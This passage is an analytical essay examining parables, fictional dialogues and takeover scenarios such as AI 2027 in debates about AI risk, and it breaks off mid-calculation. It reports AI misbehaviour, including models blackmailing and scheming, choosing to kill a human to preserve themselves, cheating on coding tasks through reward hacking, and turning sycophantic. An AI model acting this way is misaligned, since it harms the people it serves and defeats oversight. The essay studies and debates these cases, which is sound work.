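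His historical evidence includes another story, which Nate Soares of MIRI used in a 2017 talk. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," Soares said. His first explanation was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2016, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

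Soares praised a cartoon for its realism, which invites the error Yudkowsky had warned about, although Soares went on to give reasons. The passages support Barnett's reading because they present choosing an objective as a serious problem, separate from getting a machine to pursue it. Barnett also quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's conceding that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early.

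In February 2024 Yudkowsky replied to a reader who thought the essay had aged badly because language models already carried out requests as people intended. He said the essay was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before the system, given enormous power, will deliver what someone wants. He put the amount at perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits, and thought anything between a hundred and a billion would pose roughly the same problem. He said that even in 2007 he would have thought it obvious that a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the woman in the fire, because prediction requires only knowledge.

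The number of bits needed to specify human values matters less than it seems to. If training picked goals at random, it would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of hitting a particular 100-bit goal. As one commenter pointed out, an AI trained that way would be very unlikely to share people's values even if those values were much simpler. Complexity makes a practical difference when developers can steer training well enough to hit a simple goal but not a complicated one.

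Another reader defended Yudkowsky's side with a story about cultured meat. Alice wants cells that will grow into good meat in a vat, and Bob gives her a program that scores any genome for this purpose. She then knows exactly which 500 or so gene variants she needs, but she still can't put them into a cell. In the same way, a good measure of human values doesn't by itself produce a machine that pursues them. Someone replied that the comparison holds only if nobody has a way to turn a machine's knowledge into its goals, and that researchers now have several plausible plans for doing so.

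Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could connect the measure to an AI safely. If the score comes from a person pressing a button, a powerful AI could raise it by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought supervisors could stay in control, because judging a plan tends to be easier than producing one and other AI tools could help them. They disagree about how well supervision will work against a capable AI, and the Outcome Pump story can't settle that.

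Even an honest judge might fail under a powerful enough search. In 2007 a reader gave the example of taste, which was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers could choose from a much larger range of products. GPT-4's judgement, or a person's, might likewise be reliable for ordinary outcomes but not for the strange ones a superintelligence could bring about. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's essay asked only for the judgements a person would make, so demanding something better now is unfair. That is a good defence of Barnett's historical claim, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the judge will fail.

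Gwern, commenting under the essay, gave a small real example of a model that could identify what people wanted but didn't do it. Every week for about a year he asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it kept producing rhymes, even though it could point out the rhyming words when he asked. An older and much weaker OpenAI model, without the same training on human ratings, wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza on request. The training on ratings had apparently produced a preference that nobody intended. ChatGPT improved during 2024 until it got the task right closer to half the time. The stakes were low, but this example is better evidence than the pump that training can go wrong in this way. So are the later and more serious cases of reward hacking, in which models score well on a task without doing what it was for.

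### A preface after seventeen years

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that he would have used an AI if he had been writing about something AIs couldn't do. His subject was the complexity of human values, which matters because it affects what a superintelligence would have to want.

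He is right that the pump doesn't misunderstand anyone. It has no beliefs about the user's wishes, so it can't have false ones.

Some readers still found the preface hard to accept because the genies plainly stood for AI. The essay begins by sorting genies into those that share the user's values, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. Intelligence would be an odd criterion if the subject were a time machine. In another essay, from November 2007, Yudkowsky linked to this one when describing people who go astray making wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI".

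His replies to early readers support the same conclusion. One reader doubted that people would ever develop a technology whose effects they couldn't foresee, since designers test and adjust their products as they go. Yudkowsky answered with a version of the intelligence explosion argument that has a time machine in place of the AI. He said that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could produce more powerful ones, which could produce still more powerful ones, until trial and error could no longer control the result.

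The two readings are compatible. The pump can stand for any very powerful optimizer, including an AI, while the story is about what that optimizer would have to value, not what it could know. But that doesn't answer Barnett, who was complaining about how hard MIRI had expected specifying those values to be. He replied that he had never attributed the view in the preface to MIRI, and that he didn't dispute the parable. He said that parables are rarely wrong in a strict sense, and that this one didn't really have a clear thesis.

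The lack of a stated thesis is a drawback of arguing by parable. The pump has no mind, resets time, and scores the world by a single distance, and Yudkowsky doesn't say in the story which of these features are meant to apply to AI. Seventeen years later he had to defend his meaning partly by pointing to his choice of machine. If he had written in 2007 that a very powerful AI will need a great deal of information about human values in its goals, however well it understands people, critics could have disputed that claim directly. The later disagreement over what he meant supports one reader's remark that parables are good at provoking thought and bad at clear communication.

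Plain argument doesn't fully prevent misreading either. The current version of Barnett's post opens by stating what he is not claiming and repeats the point several times. He says many people still thought he was claiming it, but he could at least quote the sentences they had missed.

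## How have critics turned the warning on newer parables?

In November 2025 Barnett and two co-authors returned to the subject of parables in an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they accused of telling stories instead of giving evidence. Other critics have made the same charge against a long dialogue that Yudkowsky published that October, and a literary scholar has made it against fears of superintelligence in general. The charge is strong where a story is the only support for a forecast, but weaker where the author also gives reasons that readers can check. Several of the critics rely on invented cases themselves.

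### Mink and the dragons

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), have a stake in the question. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments in which AI models practise tasks and are rewarded for succeeding. The company's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that today's training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike human ones, and that such AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In the chapter that defends the claim about preferences, Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words of scenes at Galvanic, an imaginary company that trains an AI named Mink. They found "effectively zero empirical research" on whether current methods produce such preferences. One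 of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable.

Other reviewers noticed the same habit. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* compared the chapters' opening parables to Just So Stories. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complained of examples that "don't quite make sense".

The word count leaves out the chapter's main comparison, which is with evolution and isn't fictional. Barnett and colleagues answer it separately. Natural selection can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like childhood, where a child who grows up among people who all condemn lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

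Someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. One reader there objected that developers don't choose a network's connections one by one. They write a rule for scoring and updating the network, simple enough to fit into DNA, and see what it produces. This is a good objection to the claim of fine control, though it doesn't show that the result will be alien. Both comparisons at least concern processes that people can study, which isn't true of Mink.

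The dragons come from the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct it. They write that if people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't matter much how fast the dragons grew up, because the mature dragons would look at each other, nod, and roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

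The dragon story therefore isn't evidence, but it could still be used to work out what follows from some assumptions. If dragons stay hostile however their keepers treat them, and nobody can resist a grown dragon, then the speed of growth makes no difference. But a slow childhood would help if the keepers could learn from a young dragon's bites and raise the next one differently, or stop raising dragons. The two sides disagree about whether developers can do this with AI, and the story assumes an answer.

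Barnett and colleagues use real cases to address that question. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that developers can correct weak systems, but they say that the methods must also work on the first AI strong enough to win, and that nobody can test this in advance.

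The essay answers that there will be a long period in between, when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. One example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. Another is a line of genetically engineered humans who grow cleverer over many generations, giving everyone else time to notice problems and adjust. Unlike Microsoft, the engineered humans don't exist, so by the rule that Barnett and his co-authors applied to dragons, they aren't evidence of what would happen either. A forum reader countered with a real case, in which early humans were cleverer than other animals but didn't dominate them until one more jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe.

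### Cookies at the office

Barnett and colleagues argue, as their essay's title suggests, that no observation could count against the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond with an analogy to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, and someone could even argue that most conceivable reasons for sharing cookies aren't generous, but no sensible person would suspect poison without specific evidence.

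The cookie story depends on what its listeners already know about coworkers. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies don't change the odds that a coworker is a poisoner. Those odds were tiny to begin with, because people have known many coworkers and almost no poisoners. A chatbot's friendliness may also leave the odds of danger unchanged, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But nobody has a record of how AIs behaved once they had the power to kill everyone, so the two sides start from very different estimates, and the chatbot's friendliness doesn't narrow the difference.

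Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. Their supplement lists six cases that they think show AIs steering in "alien directions":

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
2. Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
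4. The chatbot Grok turned wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Language models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour. Hitler, for example, was a real person and was wildly antisemitic. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should not object to superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans, because the two seem to favour making humans more intelligent.

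The "human drives" theory is at least as hard to refute as the one it replaces, because people have done almost everything. A model that learned from human writing would also probably express even a very odd motive in a human way. One forum reader thought it didn't matter whether the motives are alien, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another replied that this gives up the book's argument for a different one. That is true, but the new argument still undercuts the comfort that Barnett and his co-authors take from human-like motives.

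If Yudkowsky and Soares count the misbehaviour on their list as evidence for alien drives, they must also count good behaviour as evidence against such drives. But good behaviour can be much weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 would go badly wrong if a model had alien drives, and one in 100,000 if it didn't. A bad conversation would then multiply the odds of alien drives by 10, while an ordinary one would multiply them by 0.99991. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore call friendly chat weak evidence without contradicting themselves.

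Over a million conversations, however, there should be about 100 bad ones if the drives are alien and about 10 if they aren't, and someone could count them. Neither side gives figures like these. Without them, people can't decide between the theories based on six striking incidents or on the claim that such incidents are rare.

Barnett and colleagues end by comparing the book's method to theology. They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares build untestable theories about ultrapowerful beings, explain them through allegories with ambiguous meanings, and conclude with a choice between salvation and extinction. They wouldn't call a belief theological just for being wrong. Belief in a flat Earth, for example, at least begins from observations. Of the features they list, ambiguity is the most useful for judging parables, because critics can test for it by checking whether readers draw the intended moral.

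### Arguing ahead of the evidence

Some of the essay's readers defended arguing without observations. One pointed out that deceiving its trainers might require an AI to have more ability than current models do, so people who insist on seeing this deception first would have to wait until a model is capable of it. The reader added that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the setting as artificial, although the researchers only wanted to show that the behaviour was plausible.

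This is a sound defence of a claim about what is possible. But Barnett and colleagues had said it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They asked for a theory that is supported by evidence from existing systems or makes falsifiable predictions about them. The defence doesn't offer such a theory, and the book's title goes well beyond a claim of possibility.

Real examples of machines with badly chosen goals were available long before the book. One forum reader, disputing that MIRI deserved credit for predicting the misbehaviour of today's models, cited a 1998 paper on a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned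 to drive forward and then in reverse along one straight stretch. These cases illustrate unintended results at least as clearly as Mink does, and readers can look them up, but they don't show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

Much of the forum discussion was about motives. One reader found it hard to trust people whose company profits from faster AI. Another answered that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, and that the money would probably stop if he announced that the danger was small. Barnett replied that he had been arguing publicly against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he intended to start an AI company. His history suggests that he would have written much the same without Mechanize. Yudkowsky can make the same defence, since he held his views for many years before he earned that salary. In any case, readers can check whether a chapter contains evidence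 without knowing the critics' motives.

### Gold from lead

In January 2026 a critic on the same forum attacked "narrative arguments" more generally. These arguments present a chain of events as probable because it makes a coherent story. The critic allowed that a story can help people understand evidence, but said it is never evidence itself, because someone can always tell another story with a different ending.

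The critic's best example is a parable from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A king threatens to execute any alchemist who tries and fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village. Many alchemists try anyway. The critic thought at first that the parable was about the impossibility of building a godlike AI, and discovered only later that Yudkowsky and Soares meant something else:

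| In the parable | What Yudkowsky and Soares meant | What the critic first understood |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | An AI that shares its makers' goals | A godlike AI |
| The king's punishment | AI kills everyone | OpenAI and its rivals go bankrupt |
| What follows | Nobody should try to build it | Nobody will manage to build it |

The details slightly favour the intended reading. The king also kills villagers who never tried to make gold, which fits human extinction better than bankruptcy. But a reader won't notice this without knowing the intended moral or thinking hard about the villagers.

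Both readings also depend on the assumption that the task is impossible. Readers accept this about alchemy because they know that chemical reactions can't turn one element into another, but that fact isn't evidence about AI. A third reader could point out that physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators, and conclude that controlling AI will take better tools and more time. The parable fits all three conclusions, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

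The same critic rejected the defence that some risks must be argued for before anyone can observe them. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for policymakers, describes a dilemma in which early action on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The critic answered that extinction is an extraordinary claim and that drastic measures against it need extraordinary evidence. The critic did accept cheap general preparation, such as Finland's policy of keeping essential services running through unforeseen crises. This is reasonable as a position on spending, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because people may still have to decide before that evidence is available.

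### A djinn in reply

Miller's *Book Review* (2025) opens with a parable because every chapter of the book it reviews does. An adventurer in a ruined desert city finds a djinn sealed in a brass vessel. An old sage warns her that the djinn would end war and disease as she asked, and then kill everyone. She asks why the djinn would want anything of its own, when a key opens a lock without wanting to. The sage has no answer and repeats that the outcome is certain.

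Miller also states the objection directly. He reads the book's argument as five claims that must all be true: AI develops preferences, they conflict with human values, it tries to eliminate humanity, it succeeds, and people can't learn to prevent this by trial and error. He considers the first claim the weakest, because Yudkowsky and Soares give it only about 2,500 words and support it with an analogy. In their analogy, a robotaxi that memorizes directions to the airport in Toronto is useful only there, while one that can map any city and plan its own route is far more useful. They conclude that the more capable system has begun to want to arrive.

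Miller answers that the taxi getting around a closed road, like a chess program defending its queen, is producing the outputs that its design gives for those inputs. The chess example supports him less than he thinks. The program doesn't want anything, and it defends its queen because losing it makes winning less likely. A program that could act in the wider world might protect its off switch in the same way. Miller makes a stronger point when he asks why solving many kinds of problem should give a machine lasting goals that it would defend against change, since a chess program has no such goals.

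His djinn can't settle that question. The sage is speechless because Miller wrote him that way, just as Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the dragons to be patient and hostile. An experiment did move Miller. When he reposted the review in his newsletter, Changing Lanes, he added a preface about an Anthropic report in which models graded transcripts. When the instructions said that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the instructions said that a positive grade would get the author punished, the same transcripts received positive grades 3% of the time.

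Miller concluded that the models' predictions of consequences were guiding their behavior. He called this a gesture toward a goal, though not yet a goal, and said he was changing his estimate accordingly. The result is small, but it bears on the link he had doubted, and it could have come out differently.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

The most detailed argument about whether an author can cheat with a parable took place in the comments on *On Fleshling Safety*, a 23,000-word dialogue Yudkowsky published in October 2025. He advised readers to treat it as nonfiction in a fictional frame. The speakers are two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names echo those of the inventors in Lem's *Cyberiad*.

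Trapaucius once seeded a planet with a simple self-copying chemical. On his last visit, 20,000 years ago, he found creatures of flesh hunting with bows and arrows. Klurl fears they may be dangerous by now. Trapaucius finds this absurd, because the creatures can't multiply 64-bit numbers and their brains run ten million times slower than his.

He also expects the fleshlings to obey him. Robots build their children with "korrigibility", a disposition to accept correction from their makers, and he assumes that natural selection has given the fleshlings something similar. During the debate, the share of their precious metals that he expects them to hand over rises from half to nine-tenths.

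Klurl replies that creatures could learn from their parents for many other reasons, such as love or respect, and that these might not extend to a robot in a spaceship. His reply contains some arithmetic that owes nothing to the plot. Suppose natural selection favours korrigibility by a factor of *r* over each of *n* equally good alternatives. The probability of korrigibility is then:

P = *r* ÷ (*r* + *n*)

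If *r* is 10 and *n* is 1,000, the probability is about 1%. If *r* is a trillion and *n* is 10, it is almost 100%. Trapaucius keeps naming pressures that favour the outcome he hopes for. Klurl argues that a pressure has to be strong enough to outweigh all the alternatives together, and readers can check this argument without believing anything about robots.

Then the ship arrives, and the fleshlings turn out to be modern humans with thousands of nuclear missiles. The robots abduct a woman named Karissa Sivar and build a lie detector by having her give right and wrong answers to sums. She defeats it by tensing her muscles whenever they ask for a wrong answer, so that her later lies look honest by comparison. Klurl had correctly warned Trapaucius about both nuclear weapons and deception.

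One commenter accused Yudkowsky of generalizing from fictional evidence, because Klurl's guesses come true only by the author's choice. In the commenter's parody, two characters wait for a machine to produce a random number, and one fears it will be 8,888,888,888. The other gives worse and worse reasons why it won't be. The number comes up, and the first character acts as though he had won the argument, although he never gave a reason to expect that number.

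The commenter found the same trick in the parable's details. Klurl worries about creatures that sharpen stones, but not about beavers' dams or spiders' webs. Only someone who knows human history could tell that the stones would lead to reactors. If a robot seeded many such planets, perhaps very few would produce a technological civilization.

### Prayer, carpentry and poker

A defender of the dialogue replied that Klurl doesn't claim to know what the fleshlings will do, but says that Trapaucius has ruled out too much and that a person can sometimes do better by saying "I don't know". The defender also thought that Yudkowsky had found perhaps the only way to avoid fictional evidence, because Klurl's examples of what might happen really happened on Earth.

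The critic answered that although Earth is real, the robots' discovery of it is fictional. Likewise, a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is fictional evidence for the power of prayer, even though prayer and lottery wins both exist.

The defender agreed that the lottery story was flawed and tried to explain why. It would be good evidence for prayer if it were typical of real life, but far more people pray and lose. A story about someone who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair because its ending is reasonably typical, even though some real students still can't build a table after such a class.

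A rare ending can be fair too. In the defender's third example, a poker player who needs a royal flush wishes on a star, gets a full house and loses. A full house turns up in only about one five-card deal in 694, but the moral that wishing doesn't work depends on the player missing the royal flush, which happens in 649,739 deals out of 649,740 without help from a star. So only the part of the ending that supports the moral has to be typical.

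This rule is useful, but readers can apply it only if they already have a view of what usually happens. The defender pointed out that someone who thinks most woodworking classes are useless would follow the same rule and call the carpentry story unfair. The critic accepted that fairness depends on the probabilities a person starts with, but still thought the dialogue unfair. The critic argued that readers who are repeatedly shown how much more reasonable Klurl is than Trapaucius will conclude that Klurl's predictions were reasonable too, whatever he says about not knowing.

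People could settle the carpentry question by counting how many students can build a table, but nobody has a sample of planets that robots seeded and revisited, or of superintelligent AIs. The plot gives readers no reason to change their view on whether created minds usually escape their makers' control. Those who already think so will find the dialogue fair, and those who don't will find it rigged.

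The plot doesn't even clearly support Klurl. Humans later begin building a superintelligence, and a bomb inside a mountain destroys all life on Earth before they finish. Trapaucius had planted it billions of years earlier, controlled by hidden circuits he didn't know he had. The robots were therefore never in danger. Trapaucius had insisted that the galaxy is a safe and comfortable place where something or other prevents disasters, and one reader noticed that this was true of the galaxy in the story. This didn't reassure the reader about the real world, but the ending can support complacency as easily as caution.

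### What Trapaucius never argues

An author who writes both sides of a debate also decides which arguments the loser can use. Trapaucius complains that, by Klurl's reasoning, planets might obey a million laws other than gravity and ought to fly off into space. Klurl replies that planets follow an exact law very precisely, and they drop the subject.

Another commenter thought Trapaucius had missed a better argument. Planets don't follow Newton's law exactly, which is one reason physicists replaced it with Einstein's theory, but Newton's law is accurate enough to land people on the Moon. People who trust Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow instructions reason similarly. They believe that human writing already contains the pattern of following instructions, that Anthropic's training picked it out, and that it will carry over to new situations well enough for practical purposes, whereas Trapaucius believes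 that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. The commenter allowed that trusting Claude for these reasons might be "totally delusional" but said that the dialogue doesn't show why.

In the comments, Yudkowsky said that many effective altruists still hadn't grasped that training data doesn't determine an AI's motives. They reply that training gives the AI a reason to have the right motives, or that gradient descent doesn't pick a mind at random. He doubted that the main proponents of these replies "can be rescued", but he was writing for their listeners, who he thought might be. A reader pointed out that someone could use the same mockery against people who expect training to produce coherent, dangerous goals, since they too think that training gives an AI a reason to have the motives they predict.

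The optimists think that *r* in Klurl's formula is enormous for real training, and Yudkowsky disagrees. One reader asked for a quantitative argument grounded in reality. Yudkowsky never estimates *r* or *n* for an actual AI in the dialogue's 23,000 words, and he includes no optimist who might have demanded an estimate. Leaving out the opponents' best argument is a fault in an ordinary essay too, but readers miss it more easily in a dialogue because someone seems to be arguing the other side.

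### Reading *Erewhon* literally

In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Heffernan (2024) applies the charge to the fear of superintelligence as a whole, which Heffernan traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two mathematicians who worked together at Bletchley Park. In 1951 Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In the 1960s Good remarked, while discussing how to control such a machine, that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

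Heffernan argues that the AI industry has used fiction in place of proof ever since Turing took the joke in Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon* literally. Butler's characters become afraid that machines will evolve and take over, so they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler later explained that he had been illustrating a "specious misuse of analogy" by applying Darwin's theory to things it doesn't fit.

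She makes a good case that fiction gave these men the idea, or at least helped them express it. But Turing also gives reasons for it in the passage she quotes. He expected that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. A critic can dispute both points without referring to *Erewhon*, so tracing a hypothesis to a novel doesn't show that it has no other support.

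Heffernan also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that there are very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. She objects that Hinton treats violence and manipulation as signs of advanced intelligence and projects them onto machines. The objection may be a good one, but it applies to his generalization from real animals and people, not to a generalization from fiction.

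Her own explanation of the fear is that people in the industry can't acknowledge their responsibility for damage to society and the environment, so they unconsciously replace it with an imaginary threat from machines. Like Chiang's similar diagnosis of technology executives, this leaves open whether the threat is real. It is also hard to think of an observation that would count against an unconscious motive, a complaint Barnett and his co-authors made about Yudkowsky and Soares.

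Heffernan still wants people to learn from fiction, but she recommends reading it analytically. Her example is Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play that introduced the word "robot". A factory director promises that machines will end poverty and work. Instead, the owners grow rich, workers lose their jobs, governments use robots as soldiers, and the world ends. She reads the play as an attack on treating faster production as progress, and thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes promises like the director's. The play can alert readers to the possibility that AI is enriching a few owners at everyone else's expense, but they would have to look at real wages and profits to find out whether it is.

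## Are AI takeover scenarios forecasts or fiction?

The best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027*, is a forecast told as a story. It presents its events as guesses about what would happen, and people can already check many of them. The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is fiction that illustrates a forecast, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect its ending but not its plot. In both cases, evidence for a takeover has to come from outside the story.

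*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Agent-1 appears in late 2025, and by September 2027 there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at about 50 times human speed. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. In the "race" ending, the AIs take over, and by 2035 they have covered the Earth with laboratories and data centres. Humans remain only as stored genomes and brain scans, while bioengineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in offices approving of everything.

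### Writing a best guess

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. His colleague Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team hadn't found good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. In an interview for jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo explained how they wrote one.

The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024, and after reaching an ending they threw the draft away and began again. At the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to hold war games, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. They circulated a draft in December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The team also built models of computing power, the pace of AI progress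 and other matters.

In one war game, the players had their AIs invent a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then agree to a treaty, because they could test each other daily for violations. The president also used the device to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. This is an example of what Wei Dai called fictional insight. The game isn't evidence that such a device would lead to a coup, because the players decided that it did.

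Kokotajlo says that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he wrote his scenarios to guess what would happen. He says Alexander rewrote the story to make it engaging without changing that aim. Kokotajlo had noticed the difference at an earlier workshop, where he put dates on events while other participants wrote about a day in a character's life.

A sincere guess, unlike a screenwriter's choice of villain, is some evidence of what its author believes. But it can still be wrong, and Kokotajlo had to choose one outcome at every turn. The story has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, although the team wasn't confident that he would even run. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law, which never happened.

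Choosing the most likely outcome every time also tends to make a story too fast. Suppose a plot has eight stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who picks the more likely length at every stage gets a story lasting 24 months. The average is 43 months, and the chance that every stage takes only three months is under 2%.

The team's own expectations had a similar gap. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided that this would take too long and wouldn't change the implications. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander presented the story as an 80th-percentile fast case,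 meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that their medians had been later than 2027. Readers who had taken "best guess" to mean the median would have thought the team expected AGI sooner than it did.

In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story about Sable "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible, but after a few choices the chance of that exact path is very low. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to the same outcome. To illustrate this, they describe several options at some points in the story, all of which end badly.

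### Eight lottery tickets

People often break the conjunction rule when a story is vivid, an error psychologists call the conjunction effect. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about Linda, an outspoken, bright woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

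Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in forecasts, where that explanation doesn't apply. They asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, although they were judging a more specific event. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, just as a takeover scenario gives its readers a reason for every step.

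The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 substitutes narrative technique for forecasting. In the story, the AI system Agent-2 gets smarter every day because data centres keep producing artificial training data. Marcus objects that people know how to generate and check mathematics problems, but not data on, say, how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. He also complains that when Agent-3 arrives, the story moves to the president's briefing instead of explaining how the system works.

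He is right that a scene in the White House doesn't explain how to build anything. But he also found a "decent argument" in one of the appendices that companies might have superhuman coding by 2027, so the scenario didn't rest on storytelling alone. He objected that the argument showed only that superhuman coding was possible by then, and that a takeover needs much more.

Marcus then put a number on the takeover. He supposed that it required eight independent steps, and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous:

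0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 4 in 100 billion

He concluded that the chance of such a takeover within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero", and that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Almost all of that result comes from the 5%, which he chose for illustration:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
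| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

The steps aren't independent either. If AI becomes very good at research, several later steps become more likely at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI progress is easy and each step has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each step has about a 0.5% chance. Any single step would still have about a 5% chance overall, which is the figure Marcus gave. But the chance of all eight would be about 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or 2%, which is more than 500 million times his estimate for all eight.

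Marcus also treats a late step as though it never happened. He puts it better elsewhere in the essay, where he says that a delay would move the whole timeline back. A superhuman coder that arrives in 2029 instead of 2027 still leaves six years before 2035.

His calculation also gives the chance of only one path. If 100 separate paths led to a takeover and each had a 0.4% chance, the total would be 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a reasonable answer to the charge that their plot is improbable. But they still have to show that the paths converge on takeover. Listing paths to disaster can't show that, because another 100 paths with a 0.6% chance each could lead to people staying in control.

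A beginner playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without predicting a single move, because strong players have a long record of beating weak ones. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent AIs, and the alternatives inside the Sable story can't replace it, because the same two people chose them all. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues reached two different endings from roughly the same premises, which counts against being confident of the outcome.

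The team has hoped for a tree of scenarios, and held a contest to encourage others to write some. About 15 people entered, mostly with poor work, according to Kokotajlo. More entries would show which futures people can imagine, but they wouldn't be a fair sample of what could happen. Defenders of convergence need to identify what the bad paths have in common, such as an AI with goals its makers didn't intend and nobody able to correct it, and give evidence that these conditions are likely. Yudkowsky and Soares attempt this elsewhere in the book by comparing training to evolution. The case that their ending is probable depends on those arguments, and the Sable story doesn't strengthen it.

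### Forty-five months

The *AI 2027* website also had graphs and technical appendices, which made the dates look like the output of a calculation. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind those dates. The model estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, which titotal described as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

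The simpler version of the model used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one variant, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

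t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months:

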